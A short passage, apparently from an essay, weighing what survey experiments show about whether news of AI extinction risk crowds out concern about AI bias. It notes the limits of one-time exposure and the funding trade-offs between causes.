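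The large sample makes this good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments don't show the effect of years of news coverage. They also don't show how journalists choose front-page stories, how parliaments use their time or how the field sets its research priorities. Participants could worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a foundation that spends $10 million on AI safety can't spend the same money on discrimination, climate change or volcanoes.
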